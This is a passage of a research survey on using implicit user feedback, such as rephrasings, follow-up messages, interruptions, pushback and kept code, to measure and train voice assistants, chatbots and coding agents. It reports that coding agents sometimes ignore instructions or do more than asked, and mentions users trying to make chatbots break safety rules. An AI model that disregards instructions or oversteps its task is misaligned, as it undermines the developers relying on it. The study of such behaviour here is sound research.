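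In a live A/B test lasting over two weeks, rewriting reduced the failure rate by more than 30%. Three months after launch, replacements that had significantly improved results outnumbered those that had significantly worsened them by 11.8 to 1. This ratio counts each distinct replacement once, however many people it affects.

Once such a system is running, users react to its rewritten requests as well as to Alexa's handling of their own words. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), also from the Alexa team, argues that a system that ignores this will make more errors over time. Its modified method, which tracks how well each rewrite performs, reduced failures by up to 31.22%.

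### Stopping, giving up and mishearing

The rule for ending a chain treats "stop" as a complaint, which it often is. Ponnusamy and colleagues give the example of a user who says it as soon as Alexa announces the wrong song. But someone who asks for the weather may say "stop" after hearing tomorrow's temperature, because that was all they needed. The 45-second limit prevents some of these errors, since a "stop" at the end of an album comes too late to count against the request that started it.

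Silence causes the opposite error. If Alexa plays the wrong album and the user walks away, the session counts as a success because Alexa reported no problem and the user didn't complain.

Users who give up also leave no rephrased request to learn from. *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) examined what people do when a dialogue system fails to understand their needs. About 64.3% provided more information, 17.1% switched to human customer service and 9.7% quit, so more than a quarter stopped trying with the system. Because people rephrase only if they expect it to help, developers may have the least data on the most persistent failures.

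Speech recognition errors can also hide a repeated request. If someone says "WhatsApp" twice and the assistant hears "what's up" the second time, the transcript shows two unrelated requests. In *Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants* (2015), Jiang, Awadallah and colleagues therefore compare requests by pronunciation, using a code that is the same for both phrases. The assistant could also log background speech, such as a television, as the user's next request, which would make the user seem to have changed the subject.

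### What users said about their satisfaction

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well behaviour predicts satisfaction. They asked 60 student interns at an IT company to complete ten tasks each with Cortana, Microsoft's assistant for phones, and to rate their satisfaction after every task. Five tasks used functions of the phone, such as sending a text message, and four involved searching the web. In the tenth, participants chatted with Cortana for about two minutes as if it were a person. The researchers then trained a separate model for each type of task to tell satisfying sessions from unsatisfying ones.

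| Type of task | Sessions | Accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone functions | 300 | 88.6% | 0.85 |
| Web search | 240 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| Chat | 60 | 71.5% | 0.67 |

For phone functions, repeated requests were a good sign of dissatisfaction. Participants averaged 1.68 requests in satisfying sessions and 4.12 in unsatisfying ones, where successive requests also shared more words. Cortana was 3.84 times as likely to carry out the first command immediately in a satisfying session as in an unsatisfying one. These signals may be less reliable in ordinary use, because each task in the study had a single goal, so a further command usually meant something had gone wrong. At home, someone may ask for music and then set a timer without being dissatisfied with either response.

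In the web search tasks, by contrast, the number of words that successive queries shared did not differ significantly between satisfying and unsatisfying sessions. A similar query can be either a correction or the next step, as in ordinary web search.

Participants' satisfaction with phone functions correlated more strongly with how well they thought Cortana had understood their intent (0.77) than with how well it had recognized their words (0.54). In the chats, satisfaction did not correlate significantly with speech recognition. Developers therefore can't simply use signs of general dissatisfaction as labels to improve speech recognition.

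Kiseleva and colleagues followed with two studies of Cortana in 2016. In one, *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, 60 participants reported whether they had completed each task and how much effort it took.

| Type of task | Correlation of satisfaction with completing the task | Correlation of satisfaction with effort |
|---|---|---|
| Phone functions | 0.59 | −0.64 |
| Web search | 0.10 | −0.65 |
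| Dialogue, such as planning a trip | 0.10 | −0.80 |

People often completed a search or planned a trip and were still dissatisfied because it took too much effort. The low correlations with completion may partly reflect high completion rates, at least in web search. But the results support Amazon's decision to treat the first attempt as a failure even if a later one succeeds, because each additional attempt takes more effort.

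The other study, *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, concentrated on dialogues, and participants were satisfied with 64% of them. A model that used only clicks and simple counts and timings of queries was right 71% of the time, but it identified just 30% of the unsatisfying dialogues. Accuracy rose to 81% when Kiseleva and colleagues added the similarity in sound between successive requests and measures of how participants touched and scrolled the screen. The touch and scrolling measures are not available on the devices in *Measuring User Satisfaction on Smart Speakers* (2018), which have no screen.

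Both Jiang's and Kiseleva's teams ran their studies in quiet rooms to exclude noise and interruptions. Jiang and colleagues expect people in noisy places to switch to typing more often instead of repeating themselves, so a model trained in the laboratory could miss some of their failed requests.

### Why open-ended conversation is harder

A tool that looks for rephrased requests can mistake a follow-up for a rephrasing. In one of Kiseleva's examples, the user begins with "show restaurants near me", followed by "show the best restaurants near me". The two requests are almost identical, but the second builds on a good answer to the first. *Predicting User Engagement Status for Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants* (Meng, Yue and Glass, 2020) therefore treats continuation and reformulation as separate categories, alongside fulfilment and abandonment. To tell continuation from reformulation,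 software has to work out what the user is trying to do, but in an open-ended conversation the user may have no definite goal.

*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford chatbot that talked with Alexa users about everyday life and many other topics. Users rated it 3.6 out of 5 on average. Half of the conversations lasted less than 2 minutes and 16 seconds, while one in ten lasted more than 12 minutes. A short conversation may mean that the user was bored or only had two minutes, and in either case its length doesn't show whether a particular reply was a mistake.

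*Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) used behaviour to predict the ratings people gave to open-ended conversations on Alexa. Such predictions can help developers compare whole conversations. But each rating covers many replies, so a developer can't tell from it which reply to change or what the assistant should have said.

The methods that work for Alexa can identify a better response because requests to Alexa have a limited number of interpretations. If "play music" fails and "play video" works, the developer knows what to change. But a chatbot can answer a request for advice in many ways, and the user's second message may add a new condition, as in the vegan recipe example.

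Amazon's methods also depend on many people making the same request. Ponnusamy and colleagues store each replacement in a table that applies to every user, which makes sense for a mispronounced band name. A message such as "what about the other one?" means something different in each conversation, so there is no single replacement to learn.

Even recognizing dissatisfaction is harder in such conversations. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) found that a user's next message in a text chat reveals self-reported dissatisfaction "to some extent". Changes from the user's earlier behaviour and style appeared to be useful clues, which suggests comparing users with themselves as well as with others.

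## What logs of chatbots and coding agents show

Amazon's methods don't carry over to conversations with chatbots, so researchers have to read a user's next message and decide whether the user is commenting on the previous answer. Logs of coding agents also show what users stop, undo and keep.

### Sorting the messages users write next

Researchers outside the large companies often use two public collections of chat logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M, or LMSYS for short, comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and rank the answers. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their conversation logs. According to Liu and colleagues, Arena users mainly want to evaluate models, so their conversations are shorter and contain more poorly defined tasks, while WildChat users bring longer and more complex tasks that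 are closer to everyday needs.

In 2024, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend sorted the feedback in LMSYS conversations into five classes, four of them negative. The examples below are invented replies to a pasta recipe.

| Class | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Praises the answer | "Great job!" |
| Rephrasing | Words the request differently to get a better answer | "How do I cook a simple pasta dinner?" |
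| Pointing out an error without correcting it | Says only that the answer is wrong | "That can't be right." |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | Also says how to fix it | "Carbonara has no cream in it. Use eggs." |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for information that the answer left out | "How long do I boil the pasta?" |

Liu and colleagues use the same classes and add a sixth for messages without feedback. Only 5 of the 443 messages they labelled fitted more than one class. One of these was "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step".

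The last class is the hardest to justify counting as negative feedback. A cook who asks about the boiling time may have received an incomplete recipe, but may also like the recipe and be about to make it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot, which they take to mean that the first plot didn't fully satisfy the request.

### How common feedback is, and how hard it is to find

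Most earlier labels covered only selected messages, so Liu and colleagues labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations. Agreement between two people was fairly good (κ = 0.74 for three categories and 0.60 for six). The table shows how many messages contained feedback, after the researchers dropped one LMSYS conversation with a labelling error.

| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
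|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Negative feedback was common in later messages, and positive feedback was rare throughout. These results don't establish that nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot for long is unhappy with it. The LMSYS conversations came from the set that Don-Yehiya's team had already labelled, which included only conversations with feedback. In both collections, people who got what they wanted early had less reason to stay and send later messages.

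How much feedback a study finds in logs also depends on how it defines feedback. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in only about 8% of the messages that Google developers sent to their assistant. Liu and colleagues count a politely reworded request or a question about a missing detail as negative feedback, even if the user sounds content.

Labelling messages by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues also gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, with instructions and examples. Of the messages it flagged as feedback, 61.1% were feedback (precision), and it found 35.9% of all the messages that contained feedback (recall). Its accuracy was 41.6%. These figures imply the following results for every 100 messages.

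| | Flagged as feedback | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contained feedback (67) | 24 | 43 |
| Contained no feedback (33) | 15 | 18 |

A program that flagged every message as containing feedback would have been right 67% of the time. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the model's reported accuracy was higher (55.4%) when it had to choose between positive, negative and no feedback than when it only had to detect feedback. This would be impossible if both scores came from the same labels, since merging positive and negative into one category can't create new errors.

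The model did much better on short excerpts that always ended with feedback, where it found 69.2% of the feedback. A developer who tests a classifier only on such excerpts will overestimate how well it works on a real log, where most of the difficulty is telling feedback from an ordinary next step. Newer models are probably better at this.

### Which requests lead to praise or complaints

If complaints and praise mainly reflect the quality of the answer, they shouldn't depend much on the kind of request. Liu and colleagues tested this with samples of 1,000 requests from each collection: those that led to praise, those that led to complaints, and random ones. They scored each request's toxicity with a program and its quality with a published set of criteria, such as specificity and complexity.

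| | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that led to praise | Slightly more toxic than random ones, and the lowest in quality | Slightly more toxic than random ones, and the highest in quality |
| Requests that led to complaints | Slightly more toxic and slightly lower in quality | No clear difference |
| Answers that were refusals | About 2.5% | Under 1% |

Praise in WildChat often seems to follow a good answer to a specific, difficult request, while in LMSYS it often follows the attempts described earlier to get a model to break its safety rules. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore teach the model different things depending on which dataset they used. For this reason, Liu and colleagues concentrated on negative feedback in their training experiments.

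Refusals do not seem to explain most of the complaints. Fewer than 3% of answers in any group were refusals, and the rate was about the same whether the user praised, complained or did neither. Liu and colleagues conclude that most negative feedback results from unsatisfactory answers.

The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. The researchers selected the samples with their automatic classifier, so many of the supposed complaints were probably ordinary messages, which would make real differences between the groups harder to see. Ruling out refusals still leaves other explanations, such as the user thinking of a new condition. The researchers acknowledge that they assign all feedback to the latest answer, although a user may be commenting on an earlier one.

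### Follow-up questions to a search engine

Researchers can also learn what a follow-up means by having people rate the answer before it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) did this for Naver Cue:, a South Korean conversational search engine, in *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*. They first observed 72 people using it for tasks such as choosing a dishwasher, and identified seven reasons for writing a follow-up and 11 kinds of follow-up. They then had GPT-4 sort 2,061 exchanges from the live service into these categories. Eight trained evaluators rated how well each answer met the user's intent.

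The table shows some of the results, with invented examples for a user who asked for a dishwasher under $500.

| Follow-up | Example | Linked to low ratings of the previous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Criticizing the answer | "These are washing machines." | Yes |
| Replacing a condition | "Show me compact ones instead." | Yes |
| Dropping a condition | "It can cost more than $500." | Yes |
| Adding a condition | "It should also be quiet." | No |
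| Asking for more information | "How much water does the first one use?" | No |

Under these categories, "make it vegan" adds a condition, so it wouldn't be a warning sign. Users who asked for more information generally seemed satisfied with the answer but needed more detail. This is evidence against treating every request for missing information as a complaint, as the five-class scheme does.

Ratings also varied with the reason for the follow-up. Answers after which users tried to clarify what they had meant received low ratings and tended to be uninformative. Answers that provoked a direct reaction, such as criticism, scored low on trustworthiness. A developer could therefore use the type of follow-up to decide what to fix.

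GPT-4 labeled the type of follow-up correctly only about 71% of the time in laboratory conversations. The ratings came from evaluators rather than users, and the two can disagree, as the study of recipe and DIY assistants showed. Kim and colleagues also excluded 239 exchanges in which the evaluators couldn't tell what the user wanted or considered the answer a complete failure, so the results don't show what users do after the worst answers.

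### Interruptions and pushback in coding sessions

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on its own, so besides writing a message, its users can react by stopping it midway, undoing its changes or throwing its code away. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, which are shared project folders that keep a history of every change. The developers had installed a tool from Entire.io that records their sessions and links them to the code they save.

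The September 2026 version of the data contains more than 229,000 messages from users. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. The study distinguishes three kinds of pushback:

- corrections, such as "you changed the wrong file";
- rejections, such as "undo that";
- failure reports, such as "this still doesn't work".

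Some interruptions are clear complaints. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a project's description file, but the agent started running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

Many other interruptions happen for a different reason. Claude Code can draw up a plan before it changes any code, and the step that ends planning accounts for only 0.1% of its actions but was the last action before 14.7% of the interruptions. Baumann and colleagues take this to mean that users often interrupt just before the agent starts to carry out a plan. These users may dislike the plan, but reading it may also have reminded them of something to add, in which case the plan may even have been useful.

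The kind of work also affects how often users push back. Requests to write code led to more pushback and interruptions than requests to explain or test it. For work on user interfaces, the pushback rate was 74%. A developer can immediately see that a button is in the wrong place, but a slow database query may go unnoticed for weeks. If a company compared two agents without accounting for the type of work, one could look worse only because it built more interfaces.

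### What counts as pushback

The recording tool logs interruptions directly, but someone has to decide which messages are pushback. Baumann and colleagues used a small language model to classify each message, given the conversation up to that point. Two people who labelled 90 messages agreed on 94% of them, so the distinction is reasonably clear to human readers. The model matched the human labels for 79 of 100 messages. A larger model matched 83 but would have been much more expensive to run on the full data.

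With an error rate of 21%, a reported pushback rate of 45.7% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 25%, if all the errors were false alarms, to about 67%, if they were all missed cases. The errors probably cancel out in part, but the published accuracy isn't enough to tell how much.

The model's instructions also classify some changes of mind as pushback, along with corrections. For example, "On second thought, skip the tests" counts as pushback even though the agent may have done exactly what the user asked. The instructions treat "Change the button color to blue" as an ordinary next step, although a user who never liked the original color could have written the same words.

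Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a stricter definition. They examined 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from an earlier version of SWE-chat and the rest from developers who had published their chats with a tool called SpecStory. A language model read each session as a whole, rather than labelling single messages, and listed every breakdown between the developer and the agent. A breakdown counted only if the developer had visibly objected to or corrected something, and the model had to support each case with quotations.

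The model's first list contained 29,896 cases. A second check removed almost half of them, leaving 16,118. In some of the rejected cases, the model had applied its own standard for how an agent should behave, although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. In others, it had attributed a fault to the agent without having access to the relevant files. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining cases and judged 93% genuine.

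In sessions where developers gave the agent instructions from the command line, Tang and colleagues found about 5 breakdowns per 100 user messages. More than two-thirds of these sessions came from SWE-chat, whose own analysis reports pushback in nearly half of all turns. The rates differ partly because a single breakdown can lead to several objections. The stricter evidence requirement and the treatment of changes of mind probably explain much of the remaining difference. Two companies could therefore report that users object to 5% and 46% of turns while describing similar sessions.

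*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replays recorded sessions with new agents, using a language model to imitate the original user. It counts the user as having pushed back on an action if they corrected it, objected to it or reverted it. Its rules for describing what users want also distinguish between replacing a request and refining it, which are easy to confuse. If a user learns something new and replaces one request with another, the rules record two goals. If the user only refines the same request without learning anything new, the rules record one goal with more exact requirements.

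Across 89 sessions, this method identified 491 goals, 291 of which the user would raise only after some condition was met. Often, the user was waiting for an earlier task to finish. In one session, an agent reviewed its own changes and suggested adding a short hint for users of the program, and the developer asked it to add the hint if the change was small. A rule that treated every further request as a sign of an incomplete answer would penalize the agent for a suggestion the developer liked.

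Kim, Wu and Kim replayed the sessions with two agents, one that repeated the actions the user had objected to and one that avoided them. They scored each replay by how many of the user's goals the agent achieved and how many messages the simulated user had to send. The agent that avoided the actions did better in 52 tasks and worse in 23. This suggests that the recorded objections contain information an agent can use. But the simulated users were built from the same recordings, so the test can't show that the real users would have been more satisfied.

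### Whether users keep the code

Pushback depends on what users choose to write, but developers also have to decide which code to commit, or save to the project's history. Baumann and colleagues traced each line that an agent wrote and found that 59.4% reached a commit. Developers left out most of the rest, while the agents themselves overwrote about 8%. Excluding lines that an agent later rewrote, the share that reached a commit was 65.4%.

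Code survival seems a stronger sign of approval than a friendly message because the developer has to keep working with the code, but developers can also keep code they haven't looked at closely. The table compares sessions by who wrote the committed code. The vulnerabilities are security flaws that a program found by scanning the code for known patterns.

| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's lines that reached a commit | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
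|---|---|---|
| The developer alone, with the agent as an adviser | Not applicable | 0.12 |
| The developer and the agent together | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| The agent, at least 99% of the lines | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Developers kept more of the agent's code when they left nearly all of the writing to it, although that code contained about three times as many detected vulnerabilities as jointly written code. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate could reflect either better-targeted code or less scrutiny. The vulnerabilities make low scrutiny more plausible, but they don't prove it. The two groups may have worked on different projects, and a single rule about configuring automated builds accounts for a third of all the vulnerabilities detected. Developers who left the coding to the agent also pushed back about as often as the others, so they paid attention to at least some of its work.

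Deleted code can mislead in the other direction if the developer keeps the idea but rewrites the lines. This seems rare. Baumann and colleagues examined 100 deletions and found that the code had disappeared entirely in 92. In the other eight, it reappeared with changes or resembled the code the developer committed.

The share of code that reached a commit was 44.3% in the April 2026 version of the data. The increase to 59.4% might mean that agents improved, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and the proportion of Claude Code sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Both commit shares leave out sessions that can't be matched clearly to a commit, which were more than half of all sessions in the September version.

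### Sessions that never reach the log

The recording tool saves a session together with the code it produced. If a developer gives up and discards everything, the session may never become public, so the data probably contain too few complete failures.

Baumann and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. A language model rated the success of each recorded session from 0 to 100, with an average of 73.2. If a proportion a of all sessions is missing and every missing session deserves a score of 0, the true average is

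true average = 73.2 × (1 − a).

| Missing sessions | True average |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Some of the missing sessions may also deserve more than 0, for example because the developer learned from the agent's mistakes how to solve the problem.

Missing sessions are a bigger problem for comparisons over time. Suppose that 70 of 100 sessions score 85 and the other 30 score 45, for an average of 73. An update then makes those 30 sessions fail completely, scoring 0, and the developers discard them. The log contains only the 70 good sessions, so the recorded average rises to 85 while the true average falls to 59.5. For the same reason, the proportion of code that survives could rise because an agent has become worse.

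The ratings are also uncertain. Two people who rated the same 90 sessions had an agreement of 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the language model's agreement with their combined ratings was 0.60. The model was instructed to treat thanks as a sign of success, and repeated corrections and abrupt endings as signs of failure. Sessions with a lot of pushback therefore tend to get low ratings by design, so the ratings can't be used as an independent test of whether pushback indicates failure.

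Even a complete log of the conversation doesn't include what developers do elsewhere. Someone who notices a small error may fix it in their own editor without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues note that this leaves some kinds of failure more underreported than others. Developers tend to speak up when an agent ignores an instruction or does more than they asked, but they can often repair a faulty line faster than they can describe it. Violated instructions were the most common problem in their data, at 38% of breakdowns, compared with 18% for faulty code, but the true difference may be smaller because some faulty code is fixed without being mentioned.

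Researchers who need a label for every outcome must make an assumption about silence. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim and colleagues assume that users accepted whatever they didn't object to, but acknowledge that some may have been dissatisfied without saying so. They also treat the end of the recording as the result the user wanted, although the user may have stopped halfway. Tang and colleagues make no such assumption, so the outcome is unknown for 90.67% of their breakdowns. A developer who reports a bug and then moves on to another task may have received a working fix or given up on getting one.

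### Experienced users and unexplained behaviour

Interruptions may depend on the user as much as on the agent. Anthropic examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience, and accounts of its results differ in emphasis. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks, while The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they don't intervene much more often than new users. An online summary by jc-aiwiki gives interruption rates of 5% for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users. If these figures are right, the rate nearly doubles but remains low, which would fit both accounts.

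Experienced users also give the agent more freedom. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and according to jc-aiwiki, this rises to over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, describes this as a gradual build-up of trust. It adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

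Users who give an agent more freedom can also interrupt it more. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, while a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Both may be equally satisfied with the agent, but the log will show an interruption only for the second.

This makes changes in the overall rate hard to interpret. If the rate is 5% for new users and 9% for experienced users, and 20% of users are experienced, the average is 5.8%. If the same people keep using the product until 60% of them are experienced, the average rises to 7.4%, even if the agent hasn't changed. A company can reduce this problem by comparing users with similar experience. But experienced users are also the ones who didn't quit, and they may attempt harder tasks, so the comparison still can't isolate the effect of experience.

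Tang and colleagues tried to identify causes from the conversations. In 26.85% of the breakdowns, they could tell from the log that something had gone wrong, but not why. This proportion was almost half for faulty code, because the explanation often depended on files or test results that the log didn't contain. The causes they did assign are also uncertain, since two researchers agreed on only 65% of a sample.

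Breakdowns also tended to recur within the same project. The chance of a breakdown was 52% if the previous session had one and 34% if it did not. The log is consistent with a difficult project, an agent that kept making the same mistake, or a developer who was quick to complain.

Breakdowns per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents improved during that time, but developers also moved to the command line, where Tang and colleagues found fewer than half as many breakdowns per message as in code editors. The researchers do not claim that the command line itself prevents breakdowns, because people use different agents and give them different tasks in the two settings.

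Logs like these can show how often people interrupt, object or keep the code, and when each is more common. To find out why, researchers have to ask people at the time or randomly vary one condition. For example, a company could randomly assign new users either to approve each step or to let the agent run. If the second group interrupted more, the approval setting would be the likely cause.

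## Training on whether a follow-up is positive or negative

The simplest method classifies each follow-up message as positive or negative and labels the answer before it good or bad accordingly. Training then makes answers labeled good more likely and those labeled bad less likely. The method ignores the rest of the message, so a developer can train on a complaint without knowing what caused it.

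Training a model to imitate praised answers makes good answers more likely, but it leaves complaints unused, even though they are more common than praise. Making bad answers less likely also requires limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point, because a model that drifts too far may no longer write grammatical text.

### How KTO learns from single labels

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss that uses both kinds of label and limits the drift. The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome relative to a reference point. For a request x and an answer y, let

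r = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training. If training has made the answer more likely, r is positive. In the basic version, the loss for one example is

1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer,

1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one,

where σ is the same function as in pairwise ranking, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and z is the reference point. The table shows the loss for β = 1 and z = 0.

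| Probability of the answer, compared with before training | Loss if users liked it | Loss if users disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Unchanged | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Double | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The reference point z measures how far the model has drifted overall. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each request with an answer to a different request and measuring how much training has raised the probability of these mismatched answers. Suppose users praise an answer that begins with "Certainly!", and the model doubles that answer's probability simply by starting every answer that way. If the mismatched answers also become twice as likely, z rises to 0.69 and the loss returns to 0.50. To get the loss below 0.50, the model has to learn what made the answer good for that particular request.

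The loss also gives some protection against wrong labels. When β(r − z) is −5 for an answer labelled good, the example affects the weights less than 3% as strongly as it would at 0. Labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned therefore have little effect. But r is zero for every example when training begins, so wrong labels initially count as much as right ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that correct labels that are hard to learn from may have little effect for the same reason.

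If bad examples greatly outnumber good ones, the developer can give the good ones more weight. With ten bad examples for each good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each good example 10 to 15 times. When they discarded 90% of the good examples from one dataset, KTO still produced a better model than DPO did with all the pairs.

These experiments used labels from people or models asked to judge answers. In one test, the researchers kept only one answer per request, so that no pairs remained. The model trained with KTO on this data beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on complete pairs, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points for each. KTO can therefore learn from single labels, but this doesn't show that labels inferred from ordinary conversations are accurate enough to train on.

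### Learning from praise and complaints

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) tried this with the LMSYS chat logs. They used the language model Mixtral to find feedback in about 334,000 conversations that were long enough to contain any. They extracted 173,859 examples, about 15 negative for every positive one.

The labels were noisy. In conversations that a researcher had also labelled by hand, Mixtral flagged 134 passages as feedback, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 others. But in those 58 it never confused praise with a complaint, which is the only distinction this kind of training needs.

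Don-Yehiya and colleagues first fine-tuned three models on 8,448 answers that users had apparently praised. A human annotator then compared 100 answers from each trained model with answers from the same model before fine-tuning. The annotator preferred the trained version in 69% of cases for the smallest model, 81.5% for the middle one and 77% for the largest, Mistral-7B.

Next, they trained Mistral-7B further with KTO. They used only answers that users had called wrong as negative examples, because they considered those complaints the clearest. The table shows how often each version beat the original Mistral-7B according to three automatic judges. It includes a control trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats.

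| Judge | Random chats | Praised answers | Praised answers, then KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75% | 78% | 79% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 64% | 70% | 74% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 68% | 72% | 75% |

Training on random chats produced most of the improvement. The original Mistral-7B had learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, so almost any reasonable chat could teach it something. With GPT-4 as the judge, random chats raised the win rate to 75%, from the 50% expected if two models are equal, and choosing praised answers added only three more points. With the other two judges, choosing praised answers added six and four points.

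KTO added one to four more points, but no human annotator evaluated this step. The experiment also had no control that used KTO with randomly chosen negative examples, so part of this gain may have come from further training rather than from the complaints.

The automatic judges were also unreliable for the smaller models. Eurus-RM-7B preferred the fine-tuned version of the smallest model in 31% of cases, although the human annotator preferred it in 69%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that the judges had learned mainly from the answers of stronger models.

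### Results on a model that is already a chatbot

Liu and colleagues applied KTO to Mistral-7B and to Vicuna-7B, which was already a chatbot, and tested the results on MT-Bench and WildBench. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, that people wrote to cover common types of request in LMSYS. WildBench has 1,024 requests that people selected from the same source as WildChat, and Liu and colleagues used a random 500 of them. WildBench requests are more complex than MT-Bench questions and, on average, more than five times as long. GPT-4 graded the answers to both sets.

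| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.01 |
| KTO with LMSYS | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.33 | −18.81 |
| KTO with WildChat | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.29 | 11.72 |

Mistral improved in every case, though hardly at all on WildBench with LMSYS data. Vicuna barely changed on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench. This fits the earlier experiment, in which most of the gain came from teaching the original Mistral to answer like an assistant. Vicuna could already do that, so it could benefit only if the labels showed which answers were better.

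The table gives a single value for each KTO result. Vicuna's WildBench scores with other training methods varied by about one to three points between runs, so the small loss with WildChat data could be chance. The 4.67-point loss with LMSYS data is harder to explain by chance.

WildChat data worked better than LMSYS data in all four comparisons. One possible reason is that praise on LMSYS often came from users trying to get around safety rules. Another is that WildChat contains answers from OpenAI's models, while most LMSYS conversations in the study came from a larger version of Vicuna. The quality of the answers may have mattered more than the users' reactions. Mistral reached at least 49 on WildBench when it was trained only to imitate a stronger model's new answers to randomly chosen requests.

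Wrong labels may also have contributed, since the classifier was unreliable on complete conversations. Only about 30% of the messages it called negative and 26% of those it called positive were labeled correctly. If these figures are roughly right, many of the answers treated as good or bad had received no feedback.

### Pairing a criticized answer with a better one

A complaint identifies a bad answer but doesn't supply a good one. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write the good answer, which allowed training on pairs of good and bad answers.

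GPT-4 classified messages in 148,715 WildChat conversations using nine criteria for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction. It found signs of satisfaction in 8,186 messages and dissatisfaction in 27,711. Its agreement with human experts was fairly good for satisfaction (κ = 0.69) but weaker for dissatisfaction (κ = 0.50), although the experts agreed with one another about as well as GPT-4 agreed with them.

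GPT-4 then summarized what the user seemed to want, for example "concise and direct answers", and wrote a new answer with this summary as an instruction. The dataset paired this new answer, as the preferred one, with the answer the user had criticized. In a second version of the dataset, the model to be trained wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. Because some users wanted harmful content, Shi and colleagues instructed the models to keep the preferred answers safe.

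This method uses more than polarity, but it assumes that the summary describes what the user wanted from the start. The training request contains only the conversation before the criticized answer, so if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says "make it vegan", the pair teaches the model to give a vegan recipe to people who haven't asked for one.

Shi and colleagues report that models trained on the resulting 20,281 examples improved on standard benchmarks and on their own test. In that test, GPT-4 compared answers using the summary of each user's preferences as a checklist. When it had no checklist, GPT-4 often chose the answer written without the summary. The checklist makes the test more relevant to the individual user, but it comes from the same kind of summary that guided the training answers. If GPT-4 misunderstands a complaint, the same mistake can affect both the training and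 the test. GPT-4 agreed with human judges in only 57% of these comparisons, while the human judges agreed with one another in 63%.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same dissatisfaction labels, but the current model writes a new preferred answer in each round of training. DPO then trains the model to prefer this answer to the one the user criticized. On real conversations, the prompt for the new answer includes the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. DRIFT assumes that the new answer will be better than the criticized one.

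All the methods in the table started from the same 491 conversations, in which a dissatisfied user became satisfied after the chatbot revised its answer. Each method then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two rounds on about 4,000 examples. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. The WildBench scores cannot be compared with those of Liu and colleagues, who used different grading instructions.

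| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.66 | 37.69% | 39.73% |
| The 491 conversations only | 49.11 | 42.67% | 42.06% |
| SPIN: praised answers preferred to the model's own | 37.86 | 20.56% | 29.00% |
| Iterative DPO: the model's answers with the complaint preferred to those without it | 48.94 | 41.18% | 40.14% |
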